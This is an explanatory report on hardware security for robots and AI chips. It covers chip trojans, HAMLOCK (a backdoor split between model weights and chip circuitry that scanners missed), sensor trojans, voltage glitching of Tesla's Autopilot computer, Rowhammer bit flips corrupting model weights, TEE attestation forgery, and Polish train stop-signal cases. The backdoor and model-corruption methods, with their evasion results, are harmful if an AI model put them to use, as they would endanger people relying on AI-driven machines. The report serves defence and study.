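The remedy is for the chip's designers to set their software not to use the nine types of cell that make up the five pairs. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding the nine types increased the area of the 28-nanometer Ibex by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues also found all the changes from the 2023 experiment with their new comparison method, although it produced many more false alarms at 65 nanometers.

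They recommend starting with even simpler measures, such as a cryptographic check that the layout file reaches the foundry unchanged, strict limits on who can open it, and a log of every change. Neither these measures nor ordinary images would reveal that a foundry had used the wrong dopant. Some microscopes can distinguish dopants, but examining a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

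### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

An ordinary back door in an AI model is entirely in the model's weights, which link a certain pattern in a picture to a wrong answer. Scanning tools search for this link. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) moves half of the back door into the chip that runs the model.

They changed the weights so that one to three neurons (values the network calculates on the way to its answer) become unusually high when the pattern appears. On a normal chip, the altered model still gives the right answer. In the tampered chip, a small circuit monitors these neurons, and when they are all high, another circuit raises the score of the answer the attacker wants.

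Amgain and colleagues tested this on four collections of pictures, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. The pattern was a three-by-three-pixel square. Without the trojan in the chip, the models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of the marked pictures. With it, the one-neuron version produced that answer every time, and the three-neuron version did so for 93% to 100% of marked pictures. Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

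Two tools that scan models for back doors did not flag any of the altered models. Two others, which look for suspicious pictures, did no better than guessing, even though they easily detected a conventional back door with the same kind of pattern. After the model was retrained, the attack still worked in about 90% of cases or more. This is not very surprising, since the model gives correct answers and retraining has no error to correct.

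Amgain and colleagues tried two methods that need only the inputs and outputs of the finished product, with the model already on the chip, and these failed too. The tester would probably have to guess the pattern.

The evidence about the chip is weaker. Amgain and colleagues call the circuits undetectable, but they built no chip and ran no tests for hardware trojans. They base the claim on the circuits' small size, which is at most 0.1% of the area according to their design software. The extra power is below 0.05% in most cases but reaches 3.4% in one compact design. Becker and colleagues report that comparing power consumption can reveal trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chip's size. HAMLOCK is roughly in this range, so a good laboratory might find it in some chips.

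Such a comparison requires a "golden chip", one that the laboratory knows to be clean. Laboratories usually examine some chips from the same batch under a microscope, which destroys them, and hope that the remaining ones are the same. If the foundry has altered every chip, there is no clean one to compare with.

The attacker must also be able to change both the model and the chip. Amgain and colleagues consider custom chips for small devices and vehicles, and exclude general-purpose processors and graphics chips. A robot maker who buys standard computers and loads its own model onto them is therefore much less exposed than one who gives the model to a contractor and gets back a finished chip.

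### SenTrojan: sensors with a hidden trigger

An attacker can trigger a trojan in a sensor without a network connection, because sensors react to their surroundings. Wang and colleagues built sensor trojans triggered by light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves. The attacker has to be near the machine but does not have to break into any software.

Some of their trojans add a small circuit that recognizes the signal and replaces the sensor's reading with a false one. In half of these, the circuit acts only after the signal has lasted several seconds, which is longer than a typical factory test. Other trojans add almost nothing. In one temperature sensor, Wang and colleagues only lengthened the wires. Radio interference could raise the reading by at most 5.6 °C with 1 cm wires and 27.1 °C with 10 cm wires. An inspector who noticed the longer wires would probably blame careless assembly.

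The researchers tried to trigger the trojans 50 times on each of 14 sensors, with success rates from 82% to 100%. The lowest rate came from a light sensor whose casing blocked part of the laser beam. While the trojans were inactive, the readings were more than 97% similar to those of untouched sensors. None of the trojans went off by accident during 72 hours of monitoring the light sensors and ten hours of playing recorded sound to the microphones.

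The researchers also tested several of the sensors in larger systems. In a simulation connected to a real brake sensor, the trojan set the measured pressure to zero, so the car's controller did not register the driver's braking and the car hit an obstacle. An infrared alarm failed to detect a person. In a real car, a spoken command sent as ultrasound opened the door. The trojan in a tilt sensor caused errors of up to 159 degrees. A walking robot that relied on this sensor for balance would almost certainly fall.

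Most of the prototypes were on separate circuit boards that anyone who opened the machine would see. One version for a microphone was much smaller, at about 6 by 2 mm. The trojans increased the power consumption of some sensors by as much as 16.5%, but a sensor's consumption also changes a lot in normal use, so an increase is not a reliable sign of a trojan. Wang and colleagues report silencing a microphone from up to 5.1 meters away.

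Shielding helps against signals the sensor does not need. A metal case keeps out radio waves and an opaque one keeps out lasers, but a microphone still has to let in sound, and a light sensor has to let in light. Testers can also expose a sensor to many kinds of signal before using it, which may set off a simple trojan but will miss one that responds only to a long or complicated signal. Comparing a sensor electrically with one known to be clean can reveal added circuits, though Wang and colleagues expect a change as slight as a longer wire to be hard to detect this way.

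Another suggested defence is to compare sensors with each other while the machine is running, which does not require finding the trojan in advance. If the tilt sensor indicates that a robot is lying on its side while the cameras show a level floor, something is wrong with one of them.

### How many chips to inspect

Imaging a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so a buyer can only inspect a sample. Suppose that 1% of the chips in a large shipment are altered and the buyer picks 100 at random. The probability that all 100 are clean is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the buyer has a 63% chance of finding an altered one. If only 0.1% of the chips are altered, that chance falls to 9.5%. To raise it to 95%, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

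These figures assume that the inspection never misses anything. If it recognizes only half of the altered chips, the 63% becomes 39%.

Sampling works badly against an attacker targeting a particular customer. If someone alters five chips in a shipment of 100,000 and routes them to that customer's machines, a sample of 100 would include an altered chip only about once in 200 tries.

A change to the layout file or the masks ends up in every chip made from them, so examining one chip is enough to find it, provided that the microscope can show the change. It therefore makes sense to examine a few chips from each production run thoroughly and to protect the others from tampering on the way to the buyer, for example with sealed packaging and a secret key in each chip that proves its identity. Such a key does not show that the chip was free of tampering when it left the factory.

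### Open designs

Buyers normally cannot inspect the design of a security chip. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched with partners in 2019, is an attempt to change this for the root of trust. Anyone can read and test its design files, and more than one company can make chips from them. Its main processor is Ibex, which Dorschel and colleagues altered in their experiment.

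Publishing a chip's design files is most useful against dishonest designers and suppliers of ready-made blocks, who cannot be caught with microscopes. An engineer who wanted to hide a trigger in OpenTitan would have to get it past reviewers from several organizations. But a carefully disguised trigger can look like an ordinary mistake, and publication helps only if competent people read the files.

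An open design also does not prove that a particular chip follows it. The published files describe the logic, but a manufacturer still has to turn them into a layout, usually with cells and other parts that the foundry owns and keeps secret, so an outsider needs the foundry's cooperation to compare a chip with its plans. In the Ibex experiment, for example, nothing was wrong with the public design, and the change came later.

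OpenTitan also covers only a small part of a robot. It can check the main computer's firmware, but it does not affect what is inside the AI chip, the motor drivers or the sensors.

### Several suppliers, and less power for each part

If a maker cannot be sure that a part has not been tampered with, it can buy the same kind of part from two suppliers and compare their outputs. For example, each joint of a robot could have two position sensors from different companies, and the robot could enter a safe state when they disagree. With three sensors, the robot could follow the two that agree and keep working.

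A second chip from an honest supplier would expose HAMLOCK. The altered model gives correct answers on a normal chip, so the two chips would disagree as soon as the attack began. But different chips round numbers differently, so the robot has to tolerate small disagreements, and an attacker may be able to stay within that tolerance. A second AI chip also costs money and drains the battery. A simple program that checks whether the proposed movement is safe may be more practical.

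The suppliers also have to be independent of each other. Two brands may use the same foundry or buy the same block from a third company, so one trojan can affect both. The part that compares the results also needs protection, although it can be simple enough to inspect thoroughly. The comparison may help an attacker who only wants to stop the robot, because one altered sensor is then enough to put the machine into its safe state.

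Limiting what each part can do also helps. If the main computer encrypts and signs its messages before passing them to the radio chip, a trojan in that chip can block or delay messages but cannot read or forge them. In the car door experiment, a voice command alone opened the door. The altered microphone would have been much less dangerous if the car had also required the key to be nearby. A current limiter made of a few simple components can restrict a motor's force whatever commands the chips send.

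Some parts need broad access or control to do their job. The main processor has to read sensor data and control the robot's movements, and the root of trust has to hold the keys. So expensive inspections are best reserved for these parts, and comparison and limits can cover most of the others.

### How often it happens outside laboratories

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a foundry secretly adding a trojan to a customer's design. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. Amgain and colleagues refer to back doors that researchers have found in real chips, including a programmable chip for military use, though its maker denied building one in. For AI chips, they acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents".

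This may be partly because few people look for trojans and good ones are hard to find. But attackers also have easier options. In 2025, an attacker could take control of a Unitree robot over Bluetooth, without tampering with its chips. A hardware trojan takes years of preparation and may end up in the wrong machines, so it probably appeals mainly to states, and mainly for use against targets they cannot reach through software.

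There is better evidence for related kinds of tampering. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment in transit, installed monitoring hardware and resealed the packages. It also describes a widely used type of contactless access card with a secret function in its chip. Anyone who knew about the function could bypass all the owner's protections within minutes by holding the card near a reader. This back door was part of the original design, so comparing the chip with its layout file would not have revealed it.

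The most famous allegation remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in unusually specific terms, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report and published a longer one in 2021.

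The story is weak evidence that the attack it described took place. Many companies supposedly owned the altered boards, and a single one would have settled the matter, but nobody has shown one in public in the eight years since. The attack is still technically plausible, and a company or government might have reasons to keep such a discovery secret.

Saboteurs altered the pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024. Members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, carried them because they considered mobile phones too easy to track. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

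The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them under license. The Hungarian government said that BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in Hungary. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was a front for Israel. The buyer ordered from the attackers, so they did not need to break into the supply chain.

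Criminals have also posed as honest suppliers to make money. Becker and colleagues note that in 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them meant for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control systems. As far as is known, the chips were only counterfeits, but a broker who can sell fake chips to such customers could also sell them chips containing trojans.

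Random sampling does little against a false supplier, who can alter every unit and leave the buyer no clean one for comparison. Signed firmware and identity keys do not help either if the supplier issues the keys. A ban on parts from certain countries would not necessarily have caught the pagers, which had a Taiwanese brand and Hungarian paperwork. A robot maker has a better chance of spotting a false supplier if it finds out who actually builds a part, visits the factory, and is suspicious of suppliers with no history. A saboteur targeting one customer will probably leave other customers' parts alone, so the robot maker can also buy some units anonymously through another dealer and compare them with those it received directly.

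## Physical attacks on the chips of finished machines

Attackers can target a genuine chip in a working machine, whereas a supply-chain saboteur has to reach the chip before the customer does. A chip computes correctly only under the conditions its designers planned for. If its supply voltage drops for an instant, it may skip a step, and if a program reads one part of its memory extremely often, bits stored nearby can change. Causing such errors on purpose is called fault injection. An attacker can also record the signals on the wires between the chip and its memory without disturbing the chip.

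Strangers can reach robots and cars more easily than servers in locked buildings, and often for longer. A thief can take a delivery robot home and work on it for months, while a hotel guest may have ten minutes alone with a cleaning robot in a corridor. The attacker may also be the lawful owner, who wants to unlock a paid function or copy the maker's AI model. An owner can ruin several machines for practice without anyone reporting them missing.

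### A voltage drop in Tesla's driver-assistance computer

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, runs on its own computer in the car. Secure boot and encryption protect its code and AI models from competitors but also block accident investigators from the camera recordings. In 2023 three doctoral students at TU Berlin, Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob, got past these protections. They bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* puts the cost of their tools at about €600.

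They used voltage glitching, which very briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage. If the voltage drops just as secure boot checks the software, the processor may skip the instruction that would make it stop, and then run altered code. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* quotes Werling describing the team's earlier attack on Tesla's entertainment system: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

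*Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), the program entry for a talk that December, reports that the speakers gained root access to a Tesla's computer and could extract code and user data. They also obtained a key, unique to that computer, that identifies it to Tesla's servers. Someone with this key could presumably pose as that car, but not as any other.

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, had already used voltage glitching to bypass the entire secure boot of an NVIDIA chip found in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's entertainment system. They warned that a device hidden inside the machine might let an attacker do the same during normal operation. Engineers have known about the method since the early 2000s, but makers still seemed to forget the countermeasures.

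Tesla's next Autopilot computer, introduced in 2023, had no new protection against the attack. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report that 292 of 60,083 attempts on one chip succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, that is roughly one success every six seconds. The attack is practical despite its low success rate because a failed attempt sets the attacker back very little.

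Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving models, but the key passed through memory that the researchers could read. The chip's root keys stayed safe because the hardware loads them directly into a key slot, a storage place inside the encryption circuit. Software can use a key in a slot but cannot read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend key slots wherever possible. An intruder can still misuse such a key on the captured machine, but cannot copy it to another computer.

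The theft of the weights probably matters more to other drivers than the takeover of one computer. Somebody who has hours alone with a car can already tamper with its brakes. But many Teslas presumably run the same models, so an attacker could study a stolen copy to look for a road marking that all those cars misread.

### GPUHammer: flipped bits in an AI model

Many AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU's memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Whenever a program opens a row, the neighboring rows can lose a little charge. The memory regularly refreshes every row, but if a program opens one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row may flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known for over a decade to work on the main memory of ordinary computers.

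Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness, but the attacker doesn't have to touch the machine. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, as customers of a cloud service sometimes do. They attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they tested.

They then used four of these flips against five image-recognition models. In each of 50 attempts they shifted the model in memory, so that the vulnerable cell held part of a different weight. Two of the flips ruined every model, and one model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%. These models choose among 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing would give 0.1%. The other two flips never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

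The difference lies in how a computer stores a number. The models used 16-bit weights, which work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. The value of a positive weight is normally

(1 + fraction / 1024) × 2<sup>exponent − 15</sup>

A weight of 0.75 changes as follows:

| | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 01110 (14) | 1000000000 (512) | 1.5 × 2<sup>−1</sup> = 0.75 |
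| After a flip in the first exponent bit | 11110 (30) | 1000000000 (512) | 1.5 × 2<sup>15</sup> = 49,152 |
| After a flip in the last fraction bit | 01110 (14) | 1000000001 (513) | about 1.501 × 2<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.7505 |

The exponent flip makes the weight 65,536 times larger, while the fraction flip changes it by less than 0.1%. A neural network multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds the results, so a weight of 49,152 dominates the sum, and later layers use that wrong sum. Most weights are smaller than 1, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them far too large.

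The remedy in 2025 was error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits along with the data. The A6000's version can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that it would stop their attack, but that it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, so many systems run with it switched off.

### Attacks in 2026 and the limits of error correction

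In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three successors, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. An ordinary program can then read and change other programs' data and, by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver, take over the whole computer. Google offered a $600 reward for the finding. heise online's *GPUBreach* compares this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for a dangerous flaw in its Chrome browser, and infers that the company was not very worried.

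ECC blocked all of these attacks, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) gets past it. The attack concentrates on the rows next to its target and produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in 2025. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block, which is more than ECC can repair.

With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops all programs on the card until somebody resets it. Within 18 hours the card had reported a permanent memory failure, which would entitle its owner to a replacement.

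The researchers also took over the host computer with error correction (ECC) on. In one version, three bit flips in a block cause ECC to repair the data wrongly without raising an alarm. Another version uses two flips, which raise an alarm, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program and the takeover takes less than one. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

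OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, relayed NVIDIA's advice to combine ECC with the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. NVIDIA expects this to block or substantially limit a takeover of the host. It blocks the two-flip version, but Lin and colleagues report that the three-flip version works with the IOMMU on. A driver update alone does not fix the problem either. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

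The GPUThor researchers flipped bits on four types of card, but they could enable ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the others from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly describes takeovers with ECC enabled on all four. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026. A lasting fix requires new hardware, such as memory that counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighboring rows before their bits flip.

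The researchers found no bit flips on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which the largest AI chips use, or on the newer cards they tried. Tesla's newer Autopilot computer has GDDR6, the same type of memory as the A6000, but it may not be vulnerable, since a laptop card with GDDR6 showed no flips in 2025. A robot rarely shares its GPU with strangers, so an attacker would first need another way to run a program on it. Rowhammer could then turn that limited access into full control.

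### TEE.fail: false attestation from a genuine key

Companies that rent AI servers often want to hide their data and model weights from the operator. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA therefore offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas whose contents even the server's administrator should not be able to read. Before sending any data, the customer asks for attestation, which in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) consists of one signed report from the main processor and another from the GPU.

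In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an attack on this system that they first disclosed in October 2025. They put a device called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot, where it could record all the data passing through. Their setup cost less than $1,000 in secondhand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The recorded data were encrypted, but these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used these repetitions to work out the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation. Intel's own service rated the machine as fully up to date.

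The researchers could use this key to sign false reports about any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, mentions a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also ran AI programs without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation by using the report of a GPU in a different computer. They did not have to break the GPU's own encryption. A customer would have seen valid signatures and sent confidential data to a machine whose operator could read all of it.

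Intel's older TEE for PCs encrypted the same data differently each time and checked for tampering, but it protected only 512 MB of memory. Server customers wanted a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the server designs omit these features to reach that size. Intel told the researchers that it cannot repair the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a robust hardware fix is unlikely soon, partly because the older technique was slow.

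### The dispute over physical access

Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remain outside its threat model, the list of attackers that a product should withstand. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no countermeasures.

This is a defensible answer for a guarded data center. No chip can withstand every laboratory, so a maker has to choose which attacks to defend against. An attacker using TEE.fail needs control of the server's operating system and enough time at the machine to install the interposer. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company faces a greater threat from remote intruders and other customers, and TEEs still help against those.

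Excluding physical attacks from the threats a trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist is less convincing if the customer distrusts the operator. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the customer who controls the data, but that company always has physical access to the chip. HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, told Ars Technica that he was surprised to hear that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". The article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, adds that chipmakers recommend TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a top threat. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, regardless of its location or owner.

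Guards do not stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind attestation from an AMD server processor with software alone. Rowhammer attacks on GPUs also need no physical access, so the makers' argument does not apply to them.

The argument fails for a delivery robot, because the robot works unattended on public streets. NVIDIA has released updates for a flaw in its Jetson and IGX Orin computers that an attacker can exploit only with physical access, according to heise online's *AI platforms*. Jetson computers are common in robots, so at least some physical attacks on robots count as the maker's responsibility.

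Exported AI chips may be the hardest to protect from physical attack. A hostile government that buys them has laboratories, years to work and many copies of the chip to experiment on. Anyone designing a rule that relies on a key inside the chip, such as a location check, has to assume that the owner will try to extract the key.

Makers could reasonably accept that a determined thief will sometimes take over one robot. They should worry much more about attacks in which opening one machine lets the attacker compromise others. TEE.fail is serious by this standard, because an attacker can use a key from a single server to pass off other computers as trusted until Intel finds out and revokes it.

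### Defenses by cost and coverage

| Defense | What it helps against | What it does not stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | Several flips in one block, voltage glitches, recording of memory traffic | About 6.5% of memory and 3–10% of speed on the A6000 |
| Fault detectors | Sudden changes in voltage or clock speed | Rowhammer, recording of memory traffic | Chip area, design work, occasional false alarms |
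| Tamper-evident casing | Secret opening of a machine that somebody inspects | Thieves, dishonest owners, attacks by software | Little for the seals, more for regular inspections |
| Memory encryption with integrity checks | Reading or altering data on the way to memory | Glitches inside the processor | Lower speed and extra memory, especially on large servers |
| Keys that open only one device | Spread of an attack to other machines | Takeover of the opened machine | Key management in the factory and after repairs |

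Error-correcting memory (ECC) and fault detectors are the easiest defenses to justify in a robot, because they also help against accidents. Feng and colleagues point out that worn parts, heat and an unstable power supply can produce the same corrupted states as a deliberate attack, and the robot may then hurt somebody. ECC is worth switching on even though GPUThor can defeat it, because it still corrects most errors and makes an attack slower and easier to notice.

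A fault detector is a small circuit that resets the chip when the voltage leaves its normal range. The maker has to include it when designing the chip, so it cannot protect machines already in use. If the maker can still update the software on those machines, a cheaper way to add some protection is to repeat an important check at unpredictable times, so that one glitch is not enough to bypass it.

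*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, but the newer B100 does. Encrypting this memory does not fix the main processor's attestation, though. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers keep a list of specific processors they know to be in secure places and accept only those. The list costs little and works with existing hardware, but somebody has to verify the places, and it does not help with a robot that moves around a city.

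Giving each robot its own keys is probably the best-value protection, and it would also have limited the damage from UniPwn. The keys work best when stored in key slots, and the maker's servers should be able to block the key of a stolen robot. Data that all the robots share, such as AI model weights, remain exposed if one robot leaks them.

Seals help a hospital that inspects its robots every week, but they do little against a thief who never brings the robot back. A maker can also install a switch that erases the keys when somebody opens the casing. This keeps the keys from a thief, but it complicates honest repairs, and a hard fall may trigger the switch. The robot therefore needs a way to reach a safe state without those keys.

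## Stop signals on Polish trains: an open radio command and a hidden lock

Railways have used stop codes much longer than robot makers have, and a train can reach a safe state simply by braking to a standstill. Two cases from Poland show what can still go wrong. In August 2023, outsiders halted trains with an emergency radio signal that anyone could send. Later that year, security researchers reported that trains made by the Polish company Newag contained a hidden lock that had kept them from leaving rival companies' workshops.

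### The weekend of 25 August 2023

Polish trains carry an analog radio with a function called radio-stop. A driver or signaller who sees danger, such as two trains approaching each other on one track, presses a button, and the radio broadcasts a fixed signal. Trains within range brake when they receive it.

Overnight from Friday to Saturday, someone broadcast this signal in West Pomerania, in northwestern Poland, and delayed more than 20 train services, according to Notes from Poland (2023). The Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin also played over the railway's radios. Other regions reported false signals over the weekend.

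On Sunday morning the signal went out three times in Podlaskie, in the northeast. The Associated Press' *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals* reports that five passenger trains and one cargo train stopped near Białystok. At about 1 p.m. that day, police detained two men aged 24 and 29 in an apartment in the city. One was a police officer, whom the force suspended. Prosecutors charged both with causing an imminent danger to land traffic and instilling a sense of threat, for which they faced up to eight years in prison.

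Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) gives a much higher count of nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions. The figures probably don't conflict, because the six trains near Białystok and the 20 or so delayed connections in West Pomerania are counts for single regions, and the higher figure combines stopped and delayed trains.

Nobody was hurt, and the disruption was modest for the Polish network. By comparison, a failure of electronic traffic-control systems in March 2022 led to 457 cancellations and delayed another 1,328 trains, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an article from the country's Supreme Audit Office.

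### Prank or sabotage

The cybersecurity website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and wrote that the only surprise was that nobody had thought of them sooner during the war in Ukraine. Paweł Szefernaker, a deputy interior minister, saw them as an attempt to destabilize the country before the parliamentary election on 15 October. Stanisław Żaryn, the spokesman for the security services, said the services were not ruling out any explanation. They had reason to be careful, because most military aid for Ukraine crosses Poland by rail, and Poland had by then arrested 16 people on suspicion of spying for Russia, including on the railways.

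The signal doesn't help decide between these views, because it is the same whether a bored teenager or a foreign agent sends it. The anthem shows only that the sender wanted people to think of Russia, and a prankster might want that too. The arrests in Białystok are little evidence of who was transmitting near Szczecin, on the other side of the country, two nights earlier. Investigators would need the suspects' messages and payment records, or the location of each transmitter.

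Abuse of the signal was not new. The state auditors examined disturbances from unauthorized radio-stop broadcasts going back to 2020.

The motive can also be unclear when someone stops a train without using the radio. In February 2026 a 25-year-old Moldovan pulled the emergency brakes on a train carrying oil to Ukraine. Psychiatrists found that he had been insane at the time, so he will not stand trial. The Internal Security Agency is still checking whether somebody gave him the idea, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026).

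### Why anyone could send the signal

The radio-stop signal is not encrypted, and a train cannot check who sent it. In *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, Schneier (2023) quotes the security researcher Łukasz Olejnik, who says that cheap off-the-shelf radio equipment is enough to send the command and that Polish radio and train forums had described it for years.

An official EU document on national train systems also describes radio-stop, because foreign trains on Polish lines have to obey it. EU rules let a country keep its older national train-control system on a line until it equips that line with the common European one. Trains on such a line have to carry the old equipment, so a single operator cannot simply switch radio-stop off.

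The lack of a key also has advantages. The signal works between trains of different companies without a central server, and an expired key can't cause a train to miss it. Presumably, few outsiders had a suitable transmitter when engineers designed the system.

### What Poland has replaced since

Poland is moving to GSM-R, a digital mobile network for railways that identifies its users and encrypts their calls. The project was already late in 2023. In October 2026, three years after the false stops, the infrastructure company PKP PLK finished testing GSM-R on the Central Trunk Line, which carries fast trains from the Warsaw area to the south, according to netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026). The line, one of the country's most important, is still being prepared for tests of ETCS level 2, the European control system that uses this radio to supervise the driver continuously.

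GSM-R's emergency call alerts drivers in the area but does not apply the brakes, so it is not a direct replacement for radio-stop. ETCS level 2 can stop a train by radio, and it protects most of its commands with a cryptographic check. But in 2016 Joeri de Ruiter, Richard Thomas and Tom Chothia analyzed the protocol and found that an attacker with access to the radio link could forge emergency stops, because these are sent without the check. The protocol's designers evidently preferred a stop that always gets through, as the designers of radio-stop had.

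A digital network can also fail as a whole, whereas an analog signal sent from a field reaches only the trains within its range. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that on the evening of 23 June 2026, trains all over Germany waited at stations for about two hours after the digital radio broke down.

### A US flaw reported in 2012

American freight railroads have a similar problem. A freight train can be more than two kilometers long, and it brakes when the air pressure falls in a pipe that runs its whole length. If something blocks the pipe, the rear cars do not brake. This happened on Cajon Pass in California in February 1996, when a freight train ran away downhill and two crew members died. Federal rules then required most such trains to carry a radio device at the rear that releases the air from that end when the locomotive sends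 a command.

The radio link uses a checksum, a number calculated from the message that reveals transmission errors. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum, so it does not show who sent the command. An attacker with a suitable radio could make a train brake suddenly, or possibly interfere with its brakes. The researcher Neil Smith reported the flaw to the US government in 2012. Eric Reuter found it independently and spoke about it at DEF CON in 2018. The US cybersecurity agency CISA did not publish a warning until July 2025. It lists the flaw as CVE-2025-1727 and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10.

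CISA said that railroads had known about the weakness for more than a decade, and that an attacker would need access to the tracks, special equipment and detailed knowledge. The Association of American Railroads, which sets the standard, planned to start replacing the devices in 2026, which is 14 years after the first report. By comparison, Unitree invalidated the key to its robot dogs' hidden tunnel in two days.

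The delay is partly because there are tens of thousands of devices, and partly because they have to work with each other. Railroads lend each other locomotives, and any locomotive may have to pull a train with any rear device. Since the devices can't all be changed on the same day, new ones must support the old protocol for years, and as long as they accept old commands, they also accept forged ones. Makers of robots that are meant to work together will face the same difficulty if they agree on a common stop signal without authentication and later want to add it.

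### Trains that would not leave the workshop

In 2017 Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in southwestern Poland. When the trains were due for a major inspection in 2021, Newag and two other companies bid for the work, and SPS, an independent workshop, won. After SPS serviced the first trains, they would not start.

According to Railtarget, SPS tried to tow away one of the stranded trains with a working Impuls, which then stopped as well. An Impuls in a workshop in Szczecin stopped in much the same way. More than half of these trains were out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" was blocking the trains, though 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS had to pay a penalty for every day of delay and hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out what was wrong.

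The researchers copied the software from the trains' control computers and analyzed it. They found conditions under which a train would report a fault and refuse to move. Woźniak (2024), in *Newag admits*, describes several:

- Some trains locked after standing within certain areas defined by GPS coordinates. The areas matched the sites of independent workshops.
- Some locked when they had not moved for more than 21 days, as often happens during a long inspection.
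- One train, 31WE-015, locks every year on 21 November and 21 December and unlocks on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021.

A simple programming mistake would produce the third lock's strange pattern. If the software checks whether the day is at least 21 and the month at least 11, instead of comparing complete dates, it locks the train on 21 November, releases it on 1 December and locks it again on 21 December.

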